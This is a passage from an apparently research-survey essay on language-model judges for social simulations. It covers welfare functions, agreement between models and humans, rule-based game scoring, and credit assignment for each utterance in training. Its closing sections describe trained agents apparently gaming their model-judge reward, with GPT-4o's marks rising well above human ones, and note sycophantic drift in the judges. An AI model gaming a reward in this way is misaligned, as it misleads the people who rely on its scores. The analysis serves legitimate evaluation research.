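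This problem doesn't arise in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the usual welfare functions favour joint cooperation, so researchers who test only on that game could overlook it. A scorer would also have trouble assigning blame in the mixed pair. If it uses the sum, the agent that insists on Stravinsky is at fault, but if it uses the minimum, the agent that insists on Bach is. The group's score of zero correctly records that cooperation failed, but it doesn't show which agent caused the failure.

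Stastny and colleagues suggest that two agents could first announce which welfare functions they accept and then choose a plan acceptable to both. This helps flexible agents work with strangers, but a partner can exploit their flexibility by announcing only the function it prefers.

Choosing one function for everybody wouldn't be easy either, because each lacks some attractive property. The Nash product doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's gain, but it can leave somebody worse off when there is more to share. Maximising the smallest gain avoids that result but depends on the units.

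People don't agree on a welfare function either. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) reports an experiment in which 246 parents made choices that affected two children's payoffs. It classifies 12.6% of the parents as maximising the worse-off child's outcome and 10.6% as maximising the total. The rest, about 77%, fell between the two.

### The welfare function a model supplies

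Suppose a designer prompts a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how well the group did, without mentioning sums, products or minimums. To rank outcome B above outcome A, the model still has to treat the second merchant's two extra coins as worth more than the first merchant's three. The score therefore reflects a welfare function that the designer didn't specify.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to recover such functions from models' choices. They assumed that a model ranks outcomes by a power mean of people's losses. For two equally weighted people with losses *s*₁ and *s*₂, this is

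*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p*)/2)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, *M* is the average loss. As *p* grows, *M* approaches the larger of the two losses. Suppose a model has to choose between two pairs of losses, (1, 7) and (5, 5). The first pair has a lower average but a higher maximum. At *p* = 2, both pairs give *M* = 5, so a model that chooses the first has a *p* below 2, and one that chooses the second has a *p* above 2. Each further question narrows the range for *p*.

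The method usually needed no more than ten questions, but the result depended on the starting point. In a disaster-relief scenario, the four models tested were roughly utilitarian when the search started at *p* = 1 and tended to be more egalitarian when it started at the other extreme. The models also differed from each other. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models were sycophantic, keeping to the position that the early questions seemed to favour. If so, a scoring prompt that begins with an example about total profit could change the scores for every later episode.

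Other studies disagree about which way models lean. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models distribute tasks among 12 weaker models of unequal ability. They measured efficiency as successes per unit of cost and fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Most of the models favoured efficiency and gave much more work to some recipients than to others. Their fairness scores ranged from about 0.42 to 0.64, compared with 0.82 for assigning tasks at random.

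Shi and colleagues ranked the models by fairness multiplied by efficiency, which is one possible welfare function. On that measure, only five of the 20 models beat random assignment, and none beat a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest. Limiting the length of the models' output made them favour efficiency more, while threats or temptations in the prompt could make them distribute tasks more evenly.

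*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik et al., 2026) found the opposite tendency when models divided a sum between themselves and someone else. Most of the models offered nearly equal splits, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people usually show in such experiments. But the models kept more for themselves when the same decision was presented as a currency exchange. Dividing a windfall is a different problem from giving work to people of unequal ability, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together, they suggest that the distribution a model favors depends heavily on how the case is described.

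*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure, and judged their own share. Models answered the same questions in the same order, and their answers matched those of the corresponding people in 55% to 67% of cases. Phi-4-14B, a small model, matched most often, while the much newer GPT-5.6-Terra matched in only 61% of cases.

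The models were generally stricter than people. They strongly favoured divisions in which nobody would prefer another pirate's share, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. They reasoned about fairness when asked whether a share was acceptable, but mostly about their own payoff when asked whether they wanted to swap. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) similarly found that some models behaved very differently when choosing from a list of divisions than when proposing their own.

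The models in all these studies divided resources or judged divisions, and none scored the transcript of a social simulation. But a model scoring how well a group did must make the same kind of judgement, with less explicit numbers.

Running the scorer repeatedly might not reveal its leaning. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four models allocated social budgets for Spain and Germany. Their choices were highly consistent, yet all four departed from the countries' actual budgets in similar ways. A panel of models may introduce its own leaning. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, report that models discussing moral dilemmas in a group were more utilitarian than models judging them alone.

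The simplest remedy is to keep the welfare function out of the prompt. A scorer can extract each party's gain, and code can then calculate the sum, the product and the minimum. If all three rank the agents in the same order, the choice of welfare function hardly matters. Otherwise, readers can see which value judgement the ranking depends on.

### Judging conduct directly

Asking whether an agent behaved cooperatively avoids adding up gains, but it relies on a different hidden standard. Suppose Bob returns to Alice a week after breaking his promise and asks her to help carry his apples. She refuses. Her refusal could be selfish, or it could be a fair response that discourages people from breaking promises.

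In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on cases like this, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They wrote 43,200 prompts in which one person helps or refuses to help another, who already has a good or bad reputation. The prompts varied the names, the wording and the kind of help. The model had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad".

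When the person in need had a good reputation, almost all the models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing, but they disagreed when the person had a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four rules from research on reputation. All four rules give the same verdicts on how someone treats a person with a good reputation, so the table shows only their verdicts on Alice's treatment of Bob.

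| Rule | Alice helps Bob | Alice refuses | Share of interactions in which people help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |

Most of the models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. The verdicts of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more with the situation.

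The last column comes from a mathematical model of 100 people who repeatedly decide whether to help each other. Helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the other person 5. Some people always help, some never do, and some help only those with good reputations. People tend to copy successful strategies, and everybody accepts the language model's verdicts on reputations. GPT-4o's verdicts were close to Simple Standing, but they supported little cooperation because it sometimes approved of refusing help to people in good standing.

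The figures in the table assume that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. When people hold private opinions, the verdicts of Llama 3.3 70B go from supporting the most cooperation to supporting almost none. If Carol doesn't know that Bob broke his promise, she sees Alice's refusal as cruelty and starts to think badly of Alice. Image Score ignores Bob's reputation, so it spreads fewer disagreements and still supports a moderate amount of cooperation.

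The simulated population is highly simplified, and the language models are no longer current. Pires and colleagues also don't show that real people would adopt a model's judgments. But the result is relevant to agents trained on a scorer's ratings, because training directly rewards them for following the scorer's standard. A rule that looks sensible in one episode may support little cooperation once a whole population follows it.

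Pires and colleagues could shift the models' standards with extra instructions. When they told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards Image Score, under which Alice's refusal counts against her. A designer who wants her refusal excused has to include that rule in the prompt and make sure the scorer has information about Bob's broken promise.

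## How closely model scores match people, other models and known outcomes

A model can score Alice wrongly even when its prompt contains the right rule and all the relevant facts. To find out how often this happens, researchers have compared models' scores with people's ratings, with other models' scores, and with game results that a program can determine.

### GPT-4 and the crowdworkers

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues checked their own rubric on a sample of 200 SOTOPIA episodes (an appendix counts 222, of which 42 had human players). Crowdworkers rated each character on the seven dimensions without knowing whether a person or a model had played it. GPT-4 then rated the same characters. The results apply to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but later researchers still cite them as a reason to let newer models score SOTOPIA.

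People's ratings are a useful standard only if people agree with each other. Zhou and colleagues sorted the eleven possible marks on each dimension into five groups and calculated Randolph's kappa,

κ = (*A* − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5),

where *A* is the share of cases in which two raters chose the same group, and 1/5 is the share to expect if they picked groups at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random picking. It averaged 0.503 over the seven dimensions, which means that the raters chose the same group about 60% of the time.

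The researchers compared GPT-4 with people by averaging the human marks for each character and calculating Pearson's correlation between those averages and GPT-4's marks. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of marks rise together in an exact straight-line relationship, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. It ignores the general level of the marks, so adding 2 points to every GPT-4 mark would not change it.

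| Dimension | Agreement between people (kappa) | GPT-4's correlation with people, models playing | GPT-4's correlation with people, humans playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
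| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | none given |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, is about 50% for goal completion and about 5% for secrets. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters on some dimensions when models play the characters, but only on goal completion when people play them.

Errors in the human marks limit how high the correlation can go. If chance differences between raters made up half of the variation in the human averages, even a scorer that always found the true mark would reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. The raters chose the same group for goal completion only about half the time, so GPT-4's correlation of 0.71 may understate how accurately it scores.

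People agreed most about secrets, but GPT-4 matched people least on them, probably because few characters leaked anything. Suppose two careless raters each report a leak in a random 5% of episodes. They will agree about 90% of the time, and if all their reported leaks fall in one group of marks, kappa will be 0.88, although neither can recognise a leak. A correlation, by contrast, can be low even when most marks match. When almost every mark is 0, it depends on the few episodes that differ, and GPT-4 often missed those.

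The order of the dimensions also depends on the statistic. Zhou and colleagues report a pairwise agreement rate as well. Relationship ranks second on that measure, at 95%, up from last place, and secrets ranks sixth, at 77%, down from first.

### Who gained from GPT-4's leniency

When GPT-4's marks differed from people's, they were more often higher. They were usually within or close to the raters' range, except on secrets and social rules, where they were often well above it. The averages that Zhou and colleagues publish for three of the agents suggest that GPT-4 overmarked some agents more than others, which could distort a ranking.

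| Agent | Average of seven marks, GPT-4 scoring | Average of seven marks, people scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.31 | 2.81 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.93 | 2.18 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 2.52 | 1.48 | 1.04 |

GPT-4 and people ranked the agents in the same order, but GPT-4 gave higher scores, and the difference was twice as large for the weakest agent, Llama-2, as for the strongest. More than half of Llama-2's difference came from believability, which GPT-4 scored at 8.10 and people at 4.28. Because GPT-4 raised the weakest agent's score more, the gap between the best and worst agents was 0.79 points in its scores, compared with 1.33 in people's. The comparison is rough, because people rated only a sample of the episodes that GPT-4 rated. But if the pattern is real, GPT-4 could reverse the order of two agents whose true scores are closer together.

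On the 20 hardest tasks, people's overall lead over GPT-4 agents was 0.09 when GPT-4 did the scoring and 0.18 when human raters did. The human raters also saw a larger lead for people in goal completion. For broken social rules, GPT-4 took nothing off the GPT-4 agents and 0.60 off the people, whereas the human raters took off 0.38 and 0.70. On these tasks, GPT-4 was stricter than the human raters about the goals that each side achieved against the other, so it wasn't uniformly lenient.

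### A newer check with linguists

In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much newer judges and more expert raters. They simulated 12 hours in a small town of 25 characters and gave each agent an emotional state that persists between conversations. Without it, an agent whose character was insulted in the morning may write cheerful replies to the person responsible at noon. The judges scored six dimensions: believability and social rules, which also appear in SOTOPIA, plus communication, empathy, the appropriateness of the emotions, and their continuity over time.

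Graduate-level linguists from three institutions rated a subset with the same rubric. Fu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha can treat marks of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than marks of 2 and 9, and it estimates chance agreement from the marks the raters gave. The linguists agreed most on continuity (0.871), followed by believability (0.806), appropriateness (0.774) and communication (0.737). They agreed least on empathy (0.575).

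When Fu and colleagues added Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a fourth rater and pooled the marks across dimensions, alpha was 0.825. But this figure partly measures how well the three linguists agree with each other, since they make up three of the six pairs of raters. The highest alpha for any single dimension was lower, at 0.732 for believability. Pooling can raise alpha because raters may agree that characters generally communicate better than they empathise, even if they disagree about which characters do so.

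The model's agreement with the linguists was second highest on appropriateness, at 0.626, so it must have been lower on continuity, even though the linguists agreed with each other most on continuity. The new agents also improved most on continuity. Sonnet's average continuity mark for agents running on GPT-5.2 rose from 2.09 to 6.73 with the emotional state. A gain that large would probably remain even if Sonnet's marks were quite inaccurate, but smaller gains might not.

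The check was uninformative on communication and social rules. The model gave so many communication marks near the maximum that there was little variation to compare with the linguists' marks. The subset contained almost no violations of social rules, and when violations are that rare, alpha can be low even if raters nearly always agree. If one rater gives 0 to all 100 characters and another gives 0 to 99 of them and −1 to the last, alpha is exactly 0. Fu and colleagues sensibly left social rules out of the results. Testing whether a judge notices threats or broken promises requires a sample with plenty of both.

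They call model judges a "useful but imperfect evaluation proxy", which seems fair. The agreement is better than GPT-4's in 2023, but the two studies used different raters, dimensions and statistics, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved.

### When several models agree

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers check a model's scores against those of a second or third model instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, after training small models to play SOTOPIA. Their new method, AMPO, teaches an agent when to reason at length and when to answer at once. They compared it with GRPO, a standard method that rewards each answer for being better than its group's average. They scored mainly with GPT-4o, because SOTOPIA had checked an earlier model's scores against human ratings,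 and then repeated the scoring with two other models.

| Judge | All tasks, GRPO | All tasks, AMPO | Hard tasks, GRPO | Hard tasks, AMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.87 | 8.95 | 7.44 | 7.85 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 8.55 | 8.64 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.97 | 9.08 | 8.44 | 8.58 |

These scores measure goal completion, and AMPO's are higher than GRPO's with every judge. But the scores differ far more between judges than between methods. On the hard tasks, GRPO scored 1.44 points higher with the Llama judge than with Claude, while the two methods differed by at most 0.41 points with any single judge. Comparing AMPO's score from Claude (7.31) with GRPO's from GPT-4o (7.44) would make AMPO look worse. Published SOTOPIA scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge model produced them with the same prompt.

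The Llama judge's scores were also barely lower on the hard tasks, and AMPO's lead on those tasks shrank to 0.14. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Llama being the weakest of the three models. They also note that nobody had validated the two extra judges against people on SOTOPIA, and they treat the results as supplementary.

Three judges agreeing about two methods is modest evidence in any case. If each judge picked a winner by tossing a coin, all three would pick the same one a quarter of the time. Fu and colleagues offer a harder test, because their three judges scored many more systems. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order in which two judges rank things. It averaged 0.895 between pairs of judges, apparently for the average scores of nine systems. Yet the judges disagreed about whether the emotional state had improved the continuity of agents running on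 Grok-4:

| Judge | Without emotional state | With emotional state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.37 | 5.67 | +1.30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.99 | 5.60 | −0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.91 | 6.52 | +0.62 |

A high rank correlation over nine systems mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as a system that scored 8 against one that scored 2. It is weak evidence that judges will agree when two systems have similar scores.

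When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, they may all be making the same mistake. Suppose ambiguous replies like Linnea's lead each of three judges to mistake 30% of failed negotiations for deals. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about the same failed negotiation only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a unanimous verdict is much more reliable than a single one. But if they make the same mistakes because they all treat polite assent as acceptance, their verdicts will always agree and still be wrong about 30% of the failed negotiations, the same rate as for one judge.

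Models from different companies seem likely to share some mistakes, because they read the same transcript under the same instructions and probably learned from much of the same text. *Agreement Without Alignment* reported the related problem that clearer rubrics made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

Evidence that doesn't come from model judges strengthens Wang and colleagues' result. Three people compared pairs of episodes and preferred AMPO's agents to GRPO's on goals, relationships and material benefits. In a separate buying-and-selling game, agents based on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made an average profit of 17.94 after AMPO training and 16.75 after GRPO. Fluent speech might sway human readers, and profit measures only money, but it would be surprising if such different weaknesses all favoured the same method.

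### Scores against the results of games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) collects 22 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining, bluffing games and Werewolf. Agents talk freely in many of them, but the rules alone decide who wins, so nobody needs to interpret the results. Ten models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, played each other in a tournament of 4,588 episodes.

Two of the three authors had also worked on SOTOPIA, and they used the tournament to test its rubric. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, read every transcript and rated every player on the rubric's seven dimensions. For the 18 competitive games, He and colleagues then compared each pair of players who had finished an episode with different results. A pair counted as 1 if Qwen gave the more successful player the higher average rating, 0.5 if the average ratings were equal, and 0 otherwise.

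Average agreement over 15,501 pairs was 92.5%, compared with the 50% that random marks would give. Because a tie counts as half, the remaining 7.5% could mean that the judge scored the loser higher in 7.5% of pairs, gave equal marks in 15%, or did some of both. Without the mark for goal completion, agreement was 81.0%.

The judge could see the outcome in the transcript, which makes the 92.5% much easier to achieve. If haggling episodes ended with a line like "Maeve wins", a judge could match every result by reading only that line and giving the winner one extra point for their goal. The figure therefore shows that the judge could usually find a stated result and that its average mark usually reflected it, but not that the judge could have worked out the result from the conversation. The judge would have to do that when an episode stops without a stated result, such as when Linnea says she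 will count her coins.

Not every mismatch between the average score and the outcome is a mistake. A player who wins while speaking nonsense should score high on the goal and low on believability, so their average may fall below the loser's. If agreement were 100%, the other six dimensions would never affect which player ranked higher, and there would be little reason to include them.

The 81.0% agreement has two plausible explanations. Winners may have played more believably, learned more and kept their secrets better. Or the judge may have rated their conduct more favorably because it knew they had won, a bias people also show. Cutting each transcript just before the result and having the judge score it again could separate the two explanations. If agreement on the six dimensions stayed near 81%, the conduct alone must have been enough to produce it.

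The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. In a team game, every member of the winning side forms a pair with every member of the losing side, so one episode with four villagers and two werewolves contributes eight pairs that all share a single result. He et al. didn't correct for this, so games with more players carry more weight.

The models' average scores across all their episodes tracked their Elo ratings even more closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, or 0.95 when goal completion is excluded. Averaging cancels out many individual errors. The ten models also differed greatly in ability, which makes them easier to rank than the 25 mostly similar entries in the Concordia Contest.

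All ten models averaged 0.0 for social rules, so this dimension did not distinguish between them. The scores were zero because the judge did not treat deception within a game as a violation. That is correct when a player in the werewolf role claims to be a villager, but these scores don't show whether the judge would notice a real violation.

The results are more encouraging for secrets, where GPT-4 had done worst in 2023. In Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word and have to hint at it without giving it away. A program can check whether anyone used the word as a clue or, in a similar game called Spyfall, whether anyone named a secret location. Across the ten models, these counts correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.91) with FANToM, a test of whether a model can keep track of what each person in a conversation knows. The judge's marks for secret-keeping correlated at 0.67 with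 FANToM and at 0.77 with PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model recognises when sharing information is inappropriate, but hardly at all with two tests of general knowledge. This suggests that the judge was responding to something more specific than how clever each model seemed. The evidence is indirect and based on only ten data points, and comparing the judge's marks directly with the program's counts would be more convincing.

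### Length, order and self-preference

Bias is one reason He and colleagues give for avoiding model judges. They cite Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models judging chatbot answers tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. In a social simulation, a judge with these biases might favour the character who talks most, the one who speaks first or last, or the one played by a related model. All three biases could affect scores more in a transcript with six speakers than in a comparison of two short answers.

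The SOTOPIA results are mild evidence that GPT-4 does not simply give longer answers higher marks. In the hardest tasks, people wrote an average of 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 wrote 45.5, yet GPT-4 as scorer gave people higher marks for goal completion. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for long answers from their reward, their agents used 1,617 tokens (pieces of words) per turn instead of 647, and GPT-4o's mark for goal completion fell from 8.95 to 8.64. But the agents in these comparisons differed in more than length, so the scorers may still favour long answers. A long-winded agent may negotiate worse and still get a higher mark than it deserves.

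The evidence on whether models favour their own output is mixed. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 scored its own play less generously than that of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, although the scores for its own play were already high and had less room to rise. On the hardest tasks, it missed GPT-4 agents' violations of social rules but flagged most of those by people. In *Sentipolis*, Claude and DeepSeek rated agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as more believable than those running on Kimi K2, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored the Kimi agents slightly higher. In the game tournament, the Qwen judge gave Qwen3-32B a lower average than Gemma3-12B, although Qwen3-32B had the better Elo rating. None of these cases looks like strong favouritism, but they were not controlled tests of it.

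He and colleagues shuffled the seats in every episode, and Wang and colleagues ran each task twice with GPT-4o as the partner, so that each side spoke first once. This keeps a preference for the first speaker from helping one agent overall, but it doesn't measure the preference or remove it from individual scores.

A designer could measure all three biases by changing a transcript in ways that shouldn't affect the score. Suppose Maeve sells an apple for 1.25 coins. The designer could pad her lines with pleasantries in one copy, list Linnea's profile before hers in the scoring prompt for another, and have a different model rephrase everything she says in a third while keeping every offer the same. Her score for goal completion should be the same in every version. This needs no human labels because the designer only has to compare the model's scores with each other.

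### The case for letting rules decide

He and colleagues argue that if a program can settle 22 social games without error, perhaps researchers should stop using judges. Rules cost almost nothing to apply, give the same answer every time and are not biased towards any player. They could also supply training rewards without relying on a model's opinion.

Rule-based scoring is particularly useful for detecting success that doesn't look like skill. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants try to smuggle goods past a sheriff, who can inspect their bags or take a bribe. As sheriffs, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took the bribe, which earned them more gold on average than an inspection (3.96 against 3.16). But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the game ranks players by gold. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the worst overall, inspected 84% of the bags that came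 with a bribe and ranked first. A judge who admired well-argued deals could easily have overlooked its success.

Rules can also measure some of the skills behind a result, such as perceptiveness, without anyone having to rate them. When GPT-5-mini played on the villagers' side in Werewolf, it cast 77% of its daytime votes against a werewolf, compared with 43% for random voting.

But an exact score can still measure the wrong thing. Four of the games are about cooperation or coordination, and He and colleagues report how often each model won, meaning it scored more than another player in the same episode. Suppose four players each have 10 coins, which they can put in a common pool that is doubled and shared equally. If everybody contributes, each ends with 20 coins and nobody wins. If one player keeps their 10 coins, that player ends with 25 and the others with 15. The free rider now has three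 wins, while the group's total has fallen from 80 to 70. He and colleagues state that these rates describe relative outcomes, not how often a group succeeded together. A program could count joint success just as easily if somebody chose to measure it.

A rule also catches only what its author described. In one game of Chameleon, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at the word "rugby" with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". A search for "rugby" finds no leak in those clues, though together they make the word obvious to any reader. One player later named the word in the discussion, where the search would find it, but more careful players could have revealed just as much without failing the check.

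Much of what people mean by cooperation has no winning condition. He and colleagues mention resolving a disagreement and building trust over a long time. Other examples are whether Alice was right to refuse Bob, whether Maeve's threat spoiled an otherwise good bargain, and whether strikers treated a frightened colleague decently. Designers could turn each of these into a game with points, but deciding what earns points would require the judgement they had hoped to avoid.

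The overall ranking also depends on which games are included. The ten models' ranking in the two competitive economic games had almost no correlation with their overall ranking (0.04), so a suite with more bargaining and less Werewolf would have ranked them differently. Part of that mismatch is noise, because the economic rankings were among the least stable.

Games decided by rules therefore seem more useful for testing judges than for replacing them. A designer can hide the result, have the judge work out what happened and who gained, and compare its answers with the program's. A judge that fails this test shouldn't be used to score Fruitville. Passing shows that a judge can follow events, which is a large part of extract-and-compute scoring, but its ratings of fairness or tact would still need to be checked against people's.

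### The contest's unchecked scorer

In the main text of their paper on the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues report no comparison between the scorer and human readers. They list overfitting, incoherent output from the language model and the small range of scenarios as limitations, but not mistakes in scoring.

Two of their results give indirect evidence about the scores' accuracy. Agents' returns were linked to their marks for fairness and empathy, but this only compares one automated measure of an episode with another. Statistical models using the substrate, the agent's role and the required skills also predicted scores better than a constant guess did, so the scores were not pure noise. This doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because a scorer that always scored polite refusals as agreements would be predictable too.

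One person could have done a basic check of the scorer in 83 to 125 hours, by rating 100 episodes from each of the five substrates at the pace of SOTOPIA's raters. If the scorer got the key facts right in 90% of episodes, each sample of 100 would estimate its accuracy on that substrate to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The samples would be too small to correct each agent's score separately, but large enough to show whether the scorer could usually distinguish a strike from a day's work.

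## Scoring single utterances to train agents

Even a scorer that reads every episode correctly gives each agent only one mark per episode, which is enough to rank agents but gives little guidance for training them. Suppose Maeve greets Linnea, bluffs that she paid two coins for each apple, and then offers one for 1.25 coins, which Linnea accepts. If the scorer gives Maeve 9 out of 10 for her goal, training on that mark makes all three remarks more likely, even if the bluff nearly lost her the sale. Over thousands of episodes, bad remarks would appear in more failures and their average reward would fall, but learning this way is slow. Working out which actions earned a result is called the credit assignment problem.

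In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had a language model divide the credit among individual utterances after the conversation ended. They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to play characters in SOTOPIA.

### From one mark to a reward for each remark

The training data are conversations in which GPT-4o plays both characters. A language model gives each agent an episode mark, *G*, for example for goal completion. GPT-4o then rereads the whole dialogue and rates how much each of the agent's utterances contributed. The prompt's guidelines run from 0 for no impact to 3 for a significant one, and the ratings become attributions, *A*, between 0 and 1. GPT-4o has to take the other character's responses into account, and it can't give more than 1 out of 3 to anything the agent says after achieving its goal. The reward for utterance *t* is

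*rₜ* = *G* × *Aₜ*.

With *G* = 9 and attributions of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 (on a slightly finer scale than the prompt's), Maeve's three remarks score 1.8, 7.2 and 9.0. If the negotiation had gone badly, with *G* = 2, the same remarks would have scored 0.4, 1.6 and 2.0, so good remarks still get some credit when a negotiation fails. But goal marks are never negative, so an insult that drives Linnea away can't score lower than a harmless greeting.

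Yu and colleagues calculate these rewards for three of SOTOPIA's seven dimensions: goal completion, relationship and knowledge. They put the three on a common scale by min-max rescaling and combine them:

*rₜ* = (1/*N*) Σ *γ_d* (*rₜ,d* − min *d*)/(max *d* − min *d*),

where *N* is the number of dimensions and *γ_d* is the weight of dimension *d*. In the main version, all three weights are equal.

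A lot depends on which utterances supply the minimum and maximum. If they come from the same episode, Maeve's rewards of 1.8, 7.2 and 9.0 become 0, 0.75 and 1. Unfortunately, so do the rewards of 0.4, 1.6 and 2.0 from the failed negotiation, because *G* cancels:

(*GAₜ* − *GA*min)/(*GA*max − *GA*min) = (*Aₜ* − *A*min)/(*A*max − *A*min).

For any positive *G*, the agent would then earn as much for failing as for succeeding. Yu and colleagues avoid this by taking the minimum and maximum across the whole dataset. If rewards in the dataset range from 0 to 10, the successful conversation yields 0.18, 0.72 and 0.90, and the failed one 0.04, 0.16 and 0.20. They specify the whole dataset in the text below their formula, but the notation alone doesn't make it clear, so someone reimplementing the method could easily get it wrong.

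These rewards rely on hindsight, but during training the agent produces new remarks whose consequences nobody has seen. Yu and colleagues therefore train a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a reward model. It takes the agent's goal, the dialogue so far and the new remark as input, and learns to predict the reward by minimising the squared error. The average reward minimises this error, so if an offer like Maeve's earned 0.9 in half of similar conversations and 0.1 in the other half, the reward model should predict 0.5.

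The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning) and then trains with GRPO. During GRPO, the agent writes 16 alternative replies at a given point in a dialogue, the reward model scores each one, and training favours replies that score above the group's average.

This comparison partly restores the cancellation. In its standard form, GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, so if a stubborn partner makes all 16 predictions a fifth as large, the agent learns exactly what it would have with an easy partner. This is mostly good, since the agent didn't choose its partner. But it means *G* affects training only through what the reward model has learned about which remarks tend to precede success.

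### What the agents achieved

With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained agent averaged 7.17 for goal completion on SOTOPIA's 14 hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the agent's place. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and an earlier training method called EPO (8.41) scored slightly higher than the agent. AMPO, whose agents can reason at length before they speak, reached 7.50 on the hard set. The agent's lead over GPT-4o is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues report 7.39 instead of 7.17 in a separate table, apparently for the same agent, partner and judge, a difference as large as the lead.

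The ablations are more informative. Yu and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the credit, with the behaviour-cloned model as the partner. The middle column shows each method applied to Maeve's three remarks.

| Training | Rewards when *G* = 9 | Goal completion, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning only | none | 6.76 |
| Same reward for every remark | 9, 9, 9 | 5.61 |
| All the credit to one remark | 0, 0, 9 | 6.64 |
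| Shares that add up to *G* | 0.9, 3.6, 4.5 | 6.74 |
| *G* × *A*, goal completion only | 1.8, 7.2, 9.0 | 7.21 |
| *G* × *A*, three dimensions | combined as above | 7.81 |

Rewarding every remark equally made the agent much worse than not training it further, and two of the more selective methods did not improve it. Hindsight also mattered, since the trained agent scored 6.69, slightly below behaviour cloning, when the labelling model saw only the dialogue up to each remark.

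### Whether more dimensions make the reward harder to exploit

Yu and colleagues argue that combining three dimensions reduces reward hacking. A reward model trained on goal completion alone might reward some superficial feature of successful remarks, and the other two dimensions should make this less likely. As evidence, they cite the rise from 7.21 to 7.81 and steadier training. They also found that the agent scored higher than the behaviour-cloned model on goal completion with all five partners and all five judges they tried.

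Human raters saw a much smaller improvement. Four trained annotators rated goal completion in 28 conversations per method, with two annotators per conversation. They did not know which method had produced which character. SOTOPIA-π, in the first row, is an earlier method in which a model imitates GPT conversations and then its own best ones.

| Agent | GPT-4o's average mark | People's average mark | Difference |
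|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| *G* × *A*, goal completion only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| *G* × *A*, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Adding the two dimensions to the reward raised the score GPT-4o gave by 0.60 and the score people gave by 0.09. With so few conversations, the true gain in people's scores could be larger. But the gap between GPT-4o and people grew by about half a point, and it should have shrunk if the extra dimensions had made the reward harder to exploit.

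Other results also count against the claim. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered goal completion to 6.30, below behaviour cloning. Giving any one of the three dimensions double weight lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41. Such small changes shouldn't matter so much if combining dimensions were robust in general. Yu and colleagues also tested the reward models directly by having each choose the best of several replies from the behaviour-cloned model. The three-dimensional reward model raised goal completion only to 6.85, compared with 6.97 for the one trained on goal completion alone.

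The agent also got worse at keeping secrets, which the reward did not cover. Its average score for this on the full set was −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the agent trained on goal completion alone.

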